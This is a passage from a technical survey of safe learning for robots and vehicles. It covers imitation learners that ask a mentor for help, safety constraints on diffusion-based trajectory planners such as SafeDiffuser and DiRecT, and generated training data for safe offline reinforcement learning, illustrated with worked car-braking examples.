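A parked car never crashes, but it doesn't get anywhere either. Plaut and colleagues therefore extend the result to learners that must also earn reward. They use three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

- **From constant to occasional answers.** Start with an algorithm that learns the correct action after every step. Instead, ask at random on an average of k steps out of T, and train only on those answers. The bound on errors becomes T/k times the original bound for k steps. If the original makes at most 20 errors in 1,000 steps, the new version makes at most 200 on average in 10,000 steps with 1,000 queries.
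- **From few errors to few catastrophes.** Add the distance check, so that the learner asks in unfamiliar states.
- **From few catastrophes to high reward.** This needs no change to the algorithm. The guarantee holds for every function μ that satisfies local generalisation, including functions that measure the chance of ending up in a particular group of states. The learner's states must therefore be distributed almost like the mentor's, and so it earns almost the same reward.

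Regret and the number of queries are both sublinear, meaning they grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. In two dimensions, both bounds grow as T^(5/6), ignoring constants and logarithms. T^(5/6) is 10% of the steps in a run of a million and about 3% in a run of a billion.

Regret here compares the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start, so a learner that falls into Hell at the first step loses nearly all the reward the mentor earns. But the bound applies to expected reward, so, like a cost budget, it does not limit the damage in any single run.

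### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen and colleagues use probabilities instead of distances. Their imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the action. It then keeps as plausible the models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models with equal or greater weight.

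The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one model assigns 90% probability to braking and 10% to coasting, while another assigns 60% to braking and 40% to coasting. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, coasts with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. If any plausible model assigns an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

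If the true demonstrator has prior weight w, the probability that the true model ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/w. While it remains in the set, the imitator cannot choose an action that the demonstrator would never choose. So an event that the demonstrator would never cause has probability at most α/w, provided the environment responds the same way whoever chose the action.

For an event that the demonstrator would cause with a small probability p within t steps, the guarantee is weaker. The probability that the imitator causes it while the true model stays in the set is at most

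K / (27 · [ln(y / ln(1 + y))]³),

where K = t² · A · (24/w + 12)/α³, A is the number of possible actions, and y is the cube root of K/(27p). The bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly.

A toy example shows how loose the bound is. The imitator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who leave for good if the recommendations clearly do not fit their tastes. There are about half a million possible demonstrators, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the demonstrator models have equal prior weights, α/w is about 5 in a billion, which is a strong guarantee for events the demonstrator would never cause. But for other events, the bound is below 1 only if p is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

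Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability of asking goes to zero, although the total number of queries can be infinite. Their method needs no measure of similarity, and the environment can depend on the whole past. But the list must contain the true demonstrator, and α must be much smaller than that model's prior weight, which engineers do not know. Plaut and colleagues do not need a prior, but they still require the mentor's policy to be in a known class.

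### Asking about novelty and risk

Practical methods estimate when help is needed, but without such guarantees. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends DAgger with a rule that makes the robot ask for help when its state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by training several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and calculating how much their proposed actions vary. It measures risk as 1 minus a network's estimate of the chance that the policy will reach its goal, with later successes counted slightly less.

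The engineer sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the software places each threshold so that this share of the states visited so far exceeds it. The person stays in control until the policy's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk is below its median. This budget limits the person's work but does not ensure safety. If 5% of the states are dangerous, a threshold at the top 1% misses four-fifths of the dangerous states, even if the network ranks them perfectly.

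In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. A policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 runs without help and in all 20 runs with help. A policy trained with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches constantly and decides when to step in, succeeded in 57 of 100 runs without help. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often but kept them in control for longer, so it collected about 44 human actions per successful training run, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger. The extra data may explain part of the improvement. Removing either the novelty or the risk measure from ThriftyDAgger reduced unaided success to 49 of 100 runs.

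Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory game with cards. In the HG-DAgger condition, participants watched the robots instead of playing. The other two methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, give the person control when they predict that the robot's action differs too much from the person's. LazyDAgger keeps the person in control for longer.

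| Method | Interventions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found | Mean robot idle time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger led to more completed tasks than constant supervision, probably because it is hard to watch three robots at once. But the robots still spent time idle. Unlike a robot holding a ring, a moving car can't wait for help.

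### A safe mentor who answers in time

Regret compares the learner with the mentor, so a learner with no regret crashes as often as the mentor does. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

Experiments do not always meet this condition. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) used a neural network as the expert in a driving simulator. The expert completed 84% of its test drives. The policy trained with their method, AIM, completed 82%, but it could not learn from the expert how to avoid the remaining failures. The study involved no real people, who might also tire or answer incorrectly.

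The theoretical results also assume that the mentor's answer arrives before the learner has to act. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested two rules for requesting help with 20 people who supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. The participants also had to check the objects the robot detected. Under one rule, the robot asked for help when it met a fixed threshold, such as moving less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. The other rule was a policy trained to consider both how well the robot would manage alone and how much a person's help would achieve.

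The learned policy reduced the number of alerts per session from 17.0 to 10.7, and the robot explored 14% more ground. The share of alerts that led to an intervention and measurable progress rose from 47% to 63%. The mean time from an alert until the robot was exploring effectively again fell from 14 to 11 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

An 11-second delay is small for a robot stuck behind a rock, but a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 220 m in that time. If its driver needed 11 seconds to take over, the car would have to ask for help at least 245 m from the wall to leave 25 m for full braking. An automatic fallback could stop the car while it waits for the driver, but only where stopping is safe.

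Help can also be poor even when it comes quickly. In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, every simulated helper responded immediately, but the robot took 41 seconds to recover with help from novices, compared with 29 seconds with help from experts.

### Recognising danger

A policy also has to detect when it needs help. Cai and colleagues describe a simulated drive in which the car in front suddenly turned right. The expert judged that the learner needed help, but a rule based on disagreement among several policies did not trigger a request. In another scene, the same rule triggered a request on a curve the learner could already handle.

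AIM instead trains a network to predict when the expert would intervene. It assigns a score of −1 to the expert's action and +1 to the learner's action in the same state if the two differ by more than a threshold. It also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so that the learner can ask for help before it makes the error. With expert involvement limited to 2,000 steps for each method, AIM's policy completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger's. AIM's success rate fell to 57% when scores were not passed back. But the score measures disagreement with the expert, not the resulting harm, so a harmless difference in steering can count the same as a fatal one.

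Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the distance check in their theoretical work requires perfect distances between states, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. The check can also require many more queries when the state has many dimensions. Without constants and logarithms, their bound for a run of a million steps allows queries on 10% of the steps with two dimensions, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of queries.

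Local generalisation can also fail at the boundary of the irrecoverable states. Suppose the mentor coasts until the last possible moment. At 20 m/s, the car can safely coast for one more step if it is just over 27 m from the wall, but not if it is just under 27 m. These two states are only centimetres apart, but copying the mentor's action from the farther state to the nearer one makes a crash certain, so no finite L is large enough.

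Plaut and colleagues allow any numerical encoding of the state, so an encoding could place these two states far apart. Designing one would require knowing where the boundary is, or having a distance measure that reflects it. Choosing a more cautious mentor is easier. If the mentor brakes fully from 35 m onwards, it takes the same action in all the states close to the boundary, and the learner can safely copy that action from one state to the next.

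## How can a trajectory generator be kept within safety constraints?

Many imitation policies choose one action, or a short chunk of actions, from the current observation. A trajectory generator produces a whole plan, such as the next 384 positions of a ball in a maze, so engineers can check and correct the plan before anything moves. Many recent generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a trajectory over many small steps. Engineers can apply a safety constraint at any of these steps, or only to the finished plan.

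### From noise to a path

Training starts from recorded trajectories, each written as one long list of states and actions. If τ₀ is a recording, the training software makes a noisy copy of it:

τ_k = √ᾱ_k · τ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε.

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level k rises. A network receives τ_k and k and learns to predict ε by minimising the squared error. For example, if ᾱ_k is 0.64, a coordinate of 4 m with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 3.5. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the original coordinate can be recovered as (3.5 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 4.

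To generate a trajectory, the software starts from pure noise. At each step, the network predicts the noise, and the software uses this prediction to calculate the mean μ of a slightly cleaner trajectory, then adds a little fresh noise. After every step, the software overwrites the first and last states with the required start and goal, and the network fills in a path between them. The robot usually executes only the first few actions before planning again from its new state.

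The samples resemble the recordings, but nothing in this procedure makes them satisfy a constraint. A path that cuts 1 cm into an obstacle has almost the same training loss as one that clears it by 1 cm. If the obstacle wasn't there during the recordings, the recorded paths may also run through it. *DiRecT* (Giaretta, Li and Azizan, 2026) trained a diffusion model on demonstrations of a robot arm avoiding six pillars, then widened one pillar and added two forbidden regions. Without a safety mechanism, the arm reached its target in 96 of 100 runs but met all the constraints in only 6.

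### Guiding the samples

Guidance adds a second network that scores the noisy trajectory, and shifts each denoising step in the direction that raises the score. Botteghi, Califano and colleagues (2023), in *Trajectory Generation, Control, and Safety with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, use one network V to predict reward and another to estimate the probability that the trajectory is safe. With Σ as the variance of the fresh noise, the mean of the next step becomes

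μ + Σ · (η₁ ∇V + η₂ ∇ log p(safe | τ_k)),

where η₁ and η₂ set the strength of each kind of guidance.

Suppose a pillar of radius 1 m stands at (0, 0), and the generator produces a path through the points (−2, 0), (−1, 0.3), (0, 0.6), (1, 0.3) and (2, 0). Only the middle point is inside the pillar, at a depth of 0.4 m. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the guidance reduce a safety cost equal to the depth squared. This cost falls fastest, by 0.8 per metre, if the point moves straight up. With a guidance strength of 0.25, the point moves up 0.2 m to (0, 0.8), which is still inside the pillar.

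The next denoising step may undo part of this correction, because the recorded paths ran through (0, 0.6). If each denoising step moves the point halfway back there and each guidance step halves its remaining depth inside the pillar, the point settles at a height of about 0.87 m, still 13 cm inside. Stronger guidance would move it further out, but the engineer does not know in advance how much is enough, and too much can push the path far from anything in the data.

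Botteghi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated two-jointed arm with a circular forbidden region. The software generated 64 plans at a time and selected one without a collision. In the runs they show, the arm stayed out of the region with safety guidance and entered it several times without guidance, but they report no collision rate.

Other results from the same year are less encouraging. *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that classifier guidance reduced the constraint violation of a simulated walking robot under a low ceiling from 9.4 to 0.6 but did not eliminate it. In a maze with two added obstacles, guidance slightly reduced the violation at one obstacle and increased it at the other, while the task score fell from 1.02 to 0.50.

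### Separating safety from reward

One weakness of safety guidance is that the classifier has to judge trajectories that still consist mostly of noise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the costs predicted by such classifiers had only a weak and unstable correlation with the true costs. Their method, SDGD, needs no cost classifier. It trains the diffusion model with a cost limit as an extra input and also trains it to work without one. During generation, it combines the two predictions:

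(1 + w) · (prediction with the limit) − w · (prediction without it).

In the pillar example, suppose the model places the middle point at a height of 0.6 m without a limit and at 0.9 m with a low limit. With w = 1, the combined prediction is 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 m, which is outside the pillar. If the low limit had raised the point only to 0.7 m, the result would be 0.8 m and the path would still hit the pillar, because the formula does not check the result against the constraint.

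SDGD uses ordinary guidance only for reward. Guiding plans toward high reward can also make them less safe, because the training trajectories with the highest reward often have high safety costs. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward of any training trajectory that has a safety cost in its first few steps. The penalty is large enough that even the best of these trajectories scores below the worst trajectory without an early cost.

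They penalise only the first steps because the robot executes those before it plans again, and a later plan may still avoid safety costs further ahead. This reasoning fails near irrecoverable states. For example, coasting at 20 m/s from 30 m away from the wall to 20 m away has no safety cost, but no later plan can then prevent the crash.

SDGD kept its average cost within a limit of 10 on 36 of 38 tasks from the DSRL benchmark. On the other two, its average cost was 2.7 and 4.6 times the limit. In the same comparison, FISOR met the limit on 27 tasks, and TREBI, a diffusion planner that uses classifier guidance, met it on 15. Such counts vary between studies. Seo and colleagues, for example, found that FISOR met the limit on 34 of 38 tasks.

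Chen and colleagues also swapped the two kinds of guidance, using a classifier to steer the cost and the extra input to control the reward. This version exceeded the cost limit on all five tasks they tried. In a driving simulator, with the strongest reward guidance they tested, raising w from 1 to 8 reduced the cost from 1.84 to 0.21 times the limit, but it also reduced the reward from 0.51 to 0.31.

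### Barriers during denoising

SafeDiffuser replaces guidance, which only nudges the trajectory, with a condition that every denoising step must meet. This is the control barrier condition used in safety filters, applied to how a planned point moves between denoising steps rather than to how the robot moves. A planned point has no momentum, so the software can move it in any direction.

Let b(x, y) = x² + y² − 1, which is negative inside the pillar. If u is the rate at which a planned point moves during denoising, the condition is

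∇b · u ≥ −α · b.

At each denoising step, an optimiser finds the movement closest to the one the network proposes that satisfies this condition for every point on the path. At (0, 0.6), b is −0.64. If α times the length of a step is 0.25, the point must move up by at least 0.25 × 0.64/1.2 = 0.13 m, whatever the network proposes. Each step reduces the violation by at least a quarter, so after 20 steps it is at most about 0.002.

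The violation can approach zero without reaching it. Xiao and colleagues' proof relies on random noise eventually moving the point across the edge, so their guarantee holds only with probability close to 1. In the maze, the remaining violations were less than a millionth, which is negligible for a real robot.

The added safety lowered the maze score from 1.02 to about 0.8 and raised the computing time from 0.007 to 0.107 s per denoising step. Including 50 extra steps at the end, a plan took about 33 s instead of 2 s. On the walking robot, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.31, and each denoising step took about five times as long.

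### Points that stick at the edge

A barrier can also trap a planned point on the wrong side of an obstacle. Early in denoising, the points are scattered almost at random. Suppose the middle point starts at (0, −1.3), below the pillar, while its neighbours settle above it. The network then pulls the middle point straight up toward (0, 1.2), but the barrier stops it at (0, −1). Because the pull has no sideways component, the point doesn't move around the pillar. Every planned point satisfies the constraint, but the path jumps from above the pillar to below it and back.

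Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap and propose two remedies. The relaxed version lets the optimiser violate the barrier condition early in denoising, with a penalty, and gradually removes this allowance. The time-varying version replaces b ≥ 0 with b ≥ γ, where γ starts low and rises to zero. If γ is −0.75, for example, the pillar has an effective radius of 0.5 m, and at −1 it shrinks to a point. The planned points can therefore pass through the obstacle early in denoising.

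The SafeDiffuser paper supports these remedies only with example paths. The average maze scores were 0.77 for the original method, 0.76 for the relaxed version and 0.81 for the time-varying one. With standard deviations of nearly 0.8, these differences show no clear benefit.

### Projection and rising penalties

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2025) presents three other ways to correct a path during denoising. The first, projection, replaces the path after each denoising step with the nearest path that meets the constraint. In the pillar example, projection moves the middle point from (0, 0.6) to (0, 1) in one step and leaves the other points where they are.

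The projected path still hits the pillar. The straight line from (−1, 0.3) to (0, 1) passes 0.82 m from the pillar's centre, so the robot would cut 18 cm into the pillar even though both points are safe. Placing the points closer together or adding a margin around the obstacle reduces this overlap. Projection also tends to leave points exactly on the edge, where the robot has no room for error.

The primal-dual variant does not solve for the nearest safe path. It uses a push like that of guidance but adjusts its strength λ at every step:

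λ ← max(0, λ + η · g),

where g is the size of the violation (negative if the path is safe) and η sets how fast λ changes. With a fixed strength, the middle point settled 13 cm inside the pillar. Here λ keeps rising while the point is inside, until the push cancels the pull from the denoising steps. The augmented-Lagrangian variant adds a second push in proportion to the current violation, so it responds before λ has had time to grow.

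Zhang and colleagues prove that the primal-dual variant converges to a locally optimal solution as the number of denoising steps goes to infinity. A real sampler takes finitely many steps, so it may stop before it has eliminated the violation. The constraint also applies to the average over samples, so very safe paths could offset unsafe ones. To prevent this, they propose counting only violations. But their suggested smooth approximation, g/(1 + e^(−g)), can fall to about −0.28 for a safe path, so safe paths can still partly offset unsafe ones.

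In a large maze, the total violation along a plan fell from 12.4 without constraints to 0.07 with the primal-dual variant and 0.03 with the augmented Lagrangian. Both took about 0.003 s per denoising step. SafeDiffuser and projection eliminated the violation but were slower, taking 0.22 s and 0.008 s per step, respectively.

The next table shows results for two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer, which had to keep the speed of one joint within a limit. Zhang and colleagues tested each method in 10 random environments. Diffuser is the unconstrained planner that Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022.

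| Robot and method | Violation in the plans | Violation rate during execution | Reward | Time per denoising step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Diffuser | 2.55 | 4.82% | 3,592 | 0.003 |
| Hopper, projection | 0.00 | 0.29% | 3,547 | 0.931 |
| Hopper, primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.41% | 3,551 | 0.003 |
| Hopper, augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.09% | 3,553 | 0.003 |
| Swimmer, Diffuser | 8.38 | 1.30% | 57.4 | 0.003 |
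| Swimmer, projection | 0.00 | 0.81% | 58.7 | 0.905 |
| Swimmer, primal-dual | 0.17 | 0.07% | 86.4 | 0.003 |
| Swimmer, augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.03% | 88.7 | 0.003 |

Projection produced plans with no violations, but both robots broke the limit when they carried them out. The swimmer broke it more often with projection than with the two variants whose plans were slightly unsafe. In a third test, where a rolling ball had to avoid a moving obstacle, the violation rate was 38% without constraints, 26% with projection and about 2% with each of the other variants.

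### Constraining only the finished path

DiRecT addresses a problem with correcting noisy paths, which is that a noisy point's position is a poor guide to where the finished point will be. Suppose that midway through denoising, with √ᾱ_k at 0.8, the middle point is at (0.3, −0.4), inside the pillar. Projection would move it to the nearest edge at (0.6, −0.8), on the pillar's lower side. But the network may already predict that the clean point will be at (0, 0.6), in the pillar's upper half, in which case projection pushes the point the wrong way.

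DiRecT applies the constraint to this prediction instead. Each denoising step has four parts:

1. Make an ordinary denoising step.
2. Use the network to predict the clean path from the result.
3. Find the path closest to this prediction that satisfies the constraint. The engineer can also include a cost here, such as the length of the path.
4. Multiply the difference between the two clean paths by √ᾱ_k and add it to the noisy path.

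In the example, the constraint moves the predicted clean point up by 0.4 m to (0, 1), so the noisy point moves up by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 m to (0.3, −0.08). The noisy point is still inside the pillar, but this is harmless because it is not yet part of a finished path. If the network's noise prediction stays the same, the new clean prediction is exactly (0, 1).

After the last step, DiRecT returns the corrected clean path. Giaretta and colleagues prove that this path meets the constraint if the final optimisation finds a feasible solution. This follows directly, because the constraint is part of that optimisation. The earlier corrections keep the path close to what the model learned, so that the final one does not have to change it much.

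In the main maze test, a ball had to cross a maze with added obstacles. The model generated one plan per run, and a simple controller steered the ball along it. Each method had 100 runs with the same start and goal.

| Method | Safe plans | Safe runs | Task score | Time per plan (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | 0% | 0% | 1.60 | 0.3 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 4% | 1.59 | 3.6 |
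| Projection | 100% | 22% | 1.12 | 46 |
| Primal-dual | 100% | 17% | 0.27 | 6.0 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0% | 8% | −0.01 | 5.7 |
| SafeDiffuser, original | 100% | 4% | 1.19 | 149 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 100% | 52% | 0.91 | 487 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 100% | 4% | 1.22 | 129 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 1.50 | 18 |

A plan counted as safe if it avoided the added obstacles, but the ball could not follow many of the older methods' plans because they went through the maze walls. DiRecT's plans stayed closer to the recorded paths, which do not cross the walls.

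In a harder maze with narrower gaps, DiRecT was safe in 94% of runs and projection in 78%. However, projection scored only 0.16, compared with 1.62 for DiRecT, which suggests that many of projection's balls stayed safe without reaching the goal. On the robot arm with added constraints, DiRecT was safe and successful in all 100 runs, while gradient guidance was safe in 88 and projection in 77.

The size of DiRecT's advantage is uncertain. Giaretta and colleagues themselves adapted the competing methods and added constraints on the ball's dynamics, which made some of the methods unstable. They also found that the optimiser often struggled to find a feasible path in the narrow maze within its limit of 200 iterations. DiRecT failed in 3 of 100 runs in the main test, so its true failure rate there could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence.

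DiRecT is also slow. It took 98 s per plan in the narrow maze and 0.7 s for the robot arm, whose plans were only 16 steps long. A car travelling at 20 m/s would cover 14 m in 0.7 s.

### A safe plan may still end in a crash

These results involve three different claims about a plan: that it meets the constraint, that the robot can follow it, and that it ends in a recoverable state. The next table summarises the evidence for the first two.

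| Method | Do the planned points meet the constraint? | Can the robot follow the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-classifier guidance | More often, without a guarantee | Only as far as the model has learned the dynamics |
| SDGD | More often, without a guarantee | Tested by average cost in simulation |
| SafeDiffuser | Almost exactly, with high probability | Left to a separate controller |
| Constrained Diffusers, projection | Yes, if the optimiser succeeds | Tested in simulation |
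| Constrained Diffusers, other variants | Approximately, after enough steps | Tested in simulation |
| DiRecT | Yes, if the final optimisation succeeds | Approximately, through a linear model fitted to the data |

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the gap between planning and control and leave it to later work. DiRecT comes closest to closing the gap because it requires each planned state to follow from the previous one under a linear model of the ball's motion. The real ball does not move exactly as this model predicts, so Giaretta and colleagues added a controller to correct the differences.

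None of these methods establishes the third claim. Suppose a car is 40 m from the wall and driving toward it at 20 m/s. It plans 1 s ahead and replans every 0.5 s, and its only constraint is not to touch the wall.

- The first plan is to coast. It ends 20 m from the wall, so it meets the constraint, and the car can follow it exactly. The car executes half of it and is now 30 m away.
- The second plan is also to coast, ending 10 m from the wall. The car executes half of it and is now 20 m away, where a crash is certain.
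- The third plan is to brake as hard as possible, at 8 m/s². It ends 4 m from the wall, so it still meets the constraint, even though the car will be travelling at 12 m/s. The car executes half of it.
- The car is now 11 m away at 16 m/s. Even full braking would take it 12 m in the next second, so for the first time the planner finds no safe plan.

The planner therefore detects the problem about three-quarters of a second after the car passed the 25 m mark, its last chance to stop.

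Constrained Diffusers includes a condition that could prevent this. Each planned state must keep at least a fixed share of the previous state's h, a measure of safety. With a suitable h, such as the distance left after an emergency stop, the plan would always end in a recoverable state. But the paper assumes that the robot's actions have no limits, which would let a car brake hard enough to stop within any distance.

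If h is only the distance to the wall, the condition acts too late, as it would in a safety filter. If each 0.1 s step must keep at least 90% of the remaining distance, the condition lets the car continue at 20 m/s until it is 18 m from the wall, by which point it can no longer stop.

DiRecT could instead require the last planned state to leave enough room to stop, since it accepts any constraint that its optimiser can handle. From 40 m at 20 m/s, the car could no longer plan to coast for a second, but it could plan to brake steadily at 1.8 m/s². As with RAIL, the car would then always have a stopping plan in reserve, provided it had followed the old plan exactly. Giaretta and colleagues' experiments constrain obstacles, speeds and dynamics, but they don't require the robot to be able to stop after the last step. For a task without a simple stopping formula, such as lifting an open bag, the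 engineer would need a learned estimate of which states are recoverable, and the plan's safety would depend on how accurate that estimate was.

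## Can a generative model turn mixed data into safe training data?

Reweighting can give safe, rewarding trajectories more influence on training, but only if the dataset contains some. In *OASIS*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) weighted each recorded trajectory by its reward and safety cost and trained a policy on the weighted data. This worked when the data covered the full range of behaviour, but not when very few trajectories were both safe and rewarding.

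Suppose 3 of 1,000 recorded drivers stop safely. Each of the three must count about 3,000 times as much as any other driver for them to make up 90% of the training weight, and the policy then learns almost everything from three recordings.

The experiment's published formula probably contains a sign error. It gives more weight to trajectories whose cost is further from the limit in either direction, which would favour the worst violations.

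OASIS uses a diffusion model, like those that plan trajectories, to generate new recordings instead of reweighting the real ones. The generated recordings are safer than most of the real ones, and the policy trains on them.

### Tempting and conservative data

Many algorithms that learn from recordings keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because they cannot reliably evaluate actions missing from the recordings. The policy then repeats the faults in the data. Yao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fault by comparing the recorded behaviour with the best policy that stays within the cost limit.

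- A tempting dataset comes from behaviour that earns more reward than this policy. Such behaviour must break the limit, since otherwise it would itself be the best policy.
- A conservative dataset comes from behaviour with both less reward and less cost.

If the reward measures only speed, drivers who brake too late produce tempting data, and drivers who crawl toward the wall produce conservative data. A policy that stays close to the late brakers' data crashes, and one that stays close to the slow drivers' data wastes time.

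### Generating the missing behaviour

OASIS works in five steps:

1. Cut the recordings into stretches of 32 states and train a diffusion model to generate such stretches, given their total reward and total safety cost. Hide these two numbers in a quarter of the examples, so that the model also learns to work without them.
2. Pick a real state from the recordings, fix it as the first state, and generate the next 31 under a condition of low cost and high reward.
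3. Infer the action between each pair of states with an inverse dynamics model, a network that has learned from the recordings which action leads from one state to the next.
4. Label each step with a reward and a safety cost, using two more networks trained on the recordings.
5. Train a policy on the labelled steps by safe reinforcement learning.

The generator can join parts of different recordings. Suppose one driver slows to 12 m/s by the 40 m mark and then speeds up, while another arrives there at 12 m/s after a dangerous approach and then stops gently. Joining the first driver's approach to the second driver's stop makes a safe run that neither driver made. The parts fit together because both cars have the same speed at the same place.

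### From mismatch to excess cost

Yao and colleagues connect the quality of the data to the safety of the policy with a bound. Let d_D be the distribution of states in the training data, d* the distribution that the best safe policy would visit, π the learned policy and π* the best safe one. The expected costs of the two policies then differ by at most

2·C_max/(1 − γ) · [TV(d_D, d*) + average TV(π, π*)].

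C_max is the largest cost of a single step, and γ is the discount factor. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The second term averages the difference between the two policies' actions over the states that the best policy visits.

With C_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the extra cost is 200 times the sum of the two distances. If the data differ from the ideal states by 0.05 and the policies act identically, the bound is 10. The total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once the two distances add up to 0.5.

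One step of the derivation is asserted without proof. The proof requires the states that the learned policy visits, but it uses the states in the data instead, on the grounds that the policy's states generally lie between the data and the ideal. Covariate shift can make this assumption false.

A second theorem applies the bound to generated data. It replaces the distances with the generator's error, the inverse dynamics model's error and the policy's deviation from the generated data, plus a constant that remains even if all three are zero. The inverse dynamics term is √(ε/2), where ε measures the error in the inferred actions. If ε is 0.02, this term is 0.1, which by itself allows an excess cost of 20 at γ = 0.99, the same as the cost limit in the main experiments.

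### Results on tempting data

The main test used six tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, with tempting datasets that contained few safe runs. In the Run tasks, a robot must move fast without exceeding a speed limit or crossing a boundary. In the Circle tasks, it must follow a circle that extends past the permitted area. OASIS uses BCQ-Lag in its last step, so comparing the two shows the effect of the generated data. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the reward, then the cost as a multiple of the limit.

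| Task | BCQ-Lag on the recordings | FISOR | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Run | 0.51, 1.96 | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.79 |
| Car, Run | 0.96, 2.31 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.02 |
| Drone, Run | 0.76, 5.19 | 0.44, 2.52 | 0.13, 0.79 |
| Ball, Circle | 0.76, 2.62 | 0.28, 0.00 | 0.70, 0.45 |
| Car, Circle | 0.79, 3.25 | 0.24, 0.15 | 0.76, 0.89 |
| Drone, Circle | 0.88, 3.90 | 0.49, 0.02 | 0.60, 0.25 |

OASIS was the only method whose average cost met the limit on all six tasks. FISOR met it on five, where its mean reward was 0.41, compared with 0.64 for OASIS. Safety reduced reward the most on the drone's Run task, from 0.76 to 0.13.

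On the car's Circle task, a cost of 0.89 still means the car spent about 18 of its 300 steps outside the boundary. The averages also come from only three training runs. On the car's Circle task and the drone's Run task, the reported spread is too large for all three runs to have met the limit.

Conditioning on cost and reward seems to matter more than using synthetic data as such. Yao and colleagues also generated data with an older model, a conditional variational autoencoder, which produced nearly the same trajectories whatever cost and reward they requested. Policies trained on its data met the limit on one task. When they requested low cost from OASIS, the generated cars moved inside the boundary. On the ball's Circle task, a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the recordings was enough to train a good policy.

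Yao and colleagues describe OASIS as robust to the number of denoising steps. That is true of the reward, but the cost varied. With 10, 20 and 40 steps, it was 0.72, 0.45 and 0.99 times the limit on the ball's Circle task, and 0.16, 0.79 and 0.00 on its Run task. All six values are within the limit, though 0.99 is only just within it.

### Data for the policy in training

A generator can also make training data more relevant to the policy that will use it. *Policy-Guided Diffusion* (Jackson, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) trains a diffusion model on whole recorded trajectories. When the model generates new trajectories, each denoising step shifts the actions toward ones that the current policy is likely to choose, and the model adjusts the rest of the trajectory to fit. The policy trains on these trajectories, and the model then generates a new dataset for the updated policy.

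The probability of generating a trajectory τ is approximately proportional to

p_data(τ) · [π(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · …]^λ,

where p_data is its probability under the recorded behaviour, π is the current policy, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. At λ = 0, the generator simply imitates the recordings.

The formula has no term for safety cost, so guidance toward the policy's own preferences can make unsafe behavior more common in the generated data than in the recorded data. Suppose 80% of recorded drivers coast past the point where they should brake, and the policy has learned to do the same. With λ = 1, coasting has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and braking 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so about 94% of the generated drivers coast. If 80% of the recorded drivers had braked and the policy had learned to do that instead, about 94% of the generated drivers would brake.

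More examples of coasting could be useful if each had a correct cost label, because the policy could learn from them what its own mistakes lead to. But Jackson and colleagues measured task performance, not safety. On simulated locomotion tasks, one standard algorithm scored 44.5 on the recordings, 41.1 on unguided synthetic data and 49.5 on guided synthetic data. A second algorithm improved only from 46.9 to 47.9 with guided data.

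However, their check of physical accuracy is relevant to safety. They replayed the generated actions in the simulator from the same starting state and measured how much the resulting states differed from the generated ones. Over 16 steps, the error was lower than that of PETS, a model that predicts one step at a time, so its early errors carry into later predictions. The advantage was greatest for policies unlike the one that produced the recordings.

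### Creating examples of violations

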